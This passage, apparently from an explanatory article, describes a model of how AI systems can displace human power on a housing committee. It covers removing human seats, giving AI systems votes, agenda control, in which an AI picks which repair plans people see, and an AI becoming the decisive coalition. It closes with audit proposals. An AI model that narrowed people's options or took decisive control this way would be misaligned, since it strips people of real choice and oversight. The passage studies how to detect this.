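Removing two seats is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. Giving seats to AI systems is *AI enfranchisement*. With two AI systems on the committee, the three people can still win a vote, but only if they all agree. With three AI systems, the people can't win without an AI system's vote.

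The other route in the model is *agenda control*, in which AI shapes the alternatives people see. If five people vote on two repair plans that an AI system picked from ten, any three of them can choose between those two, but no group can choose one of the eight they never saw. Their position is much like Yusuf's with his list of jobs, except that the result affects everyone in the building.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI system, so researchers have to record who is in it as well as how many coalitions remain.

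Official rules may not show who is decisive. If the five people on the committee approve every AI recommendation without reading it, all ten minimal coalitions still consist of people under the rules. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. For the housing committee, an audit could test whether the members catch deliberately bad repair plans.
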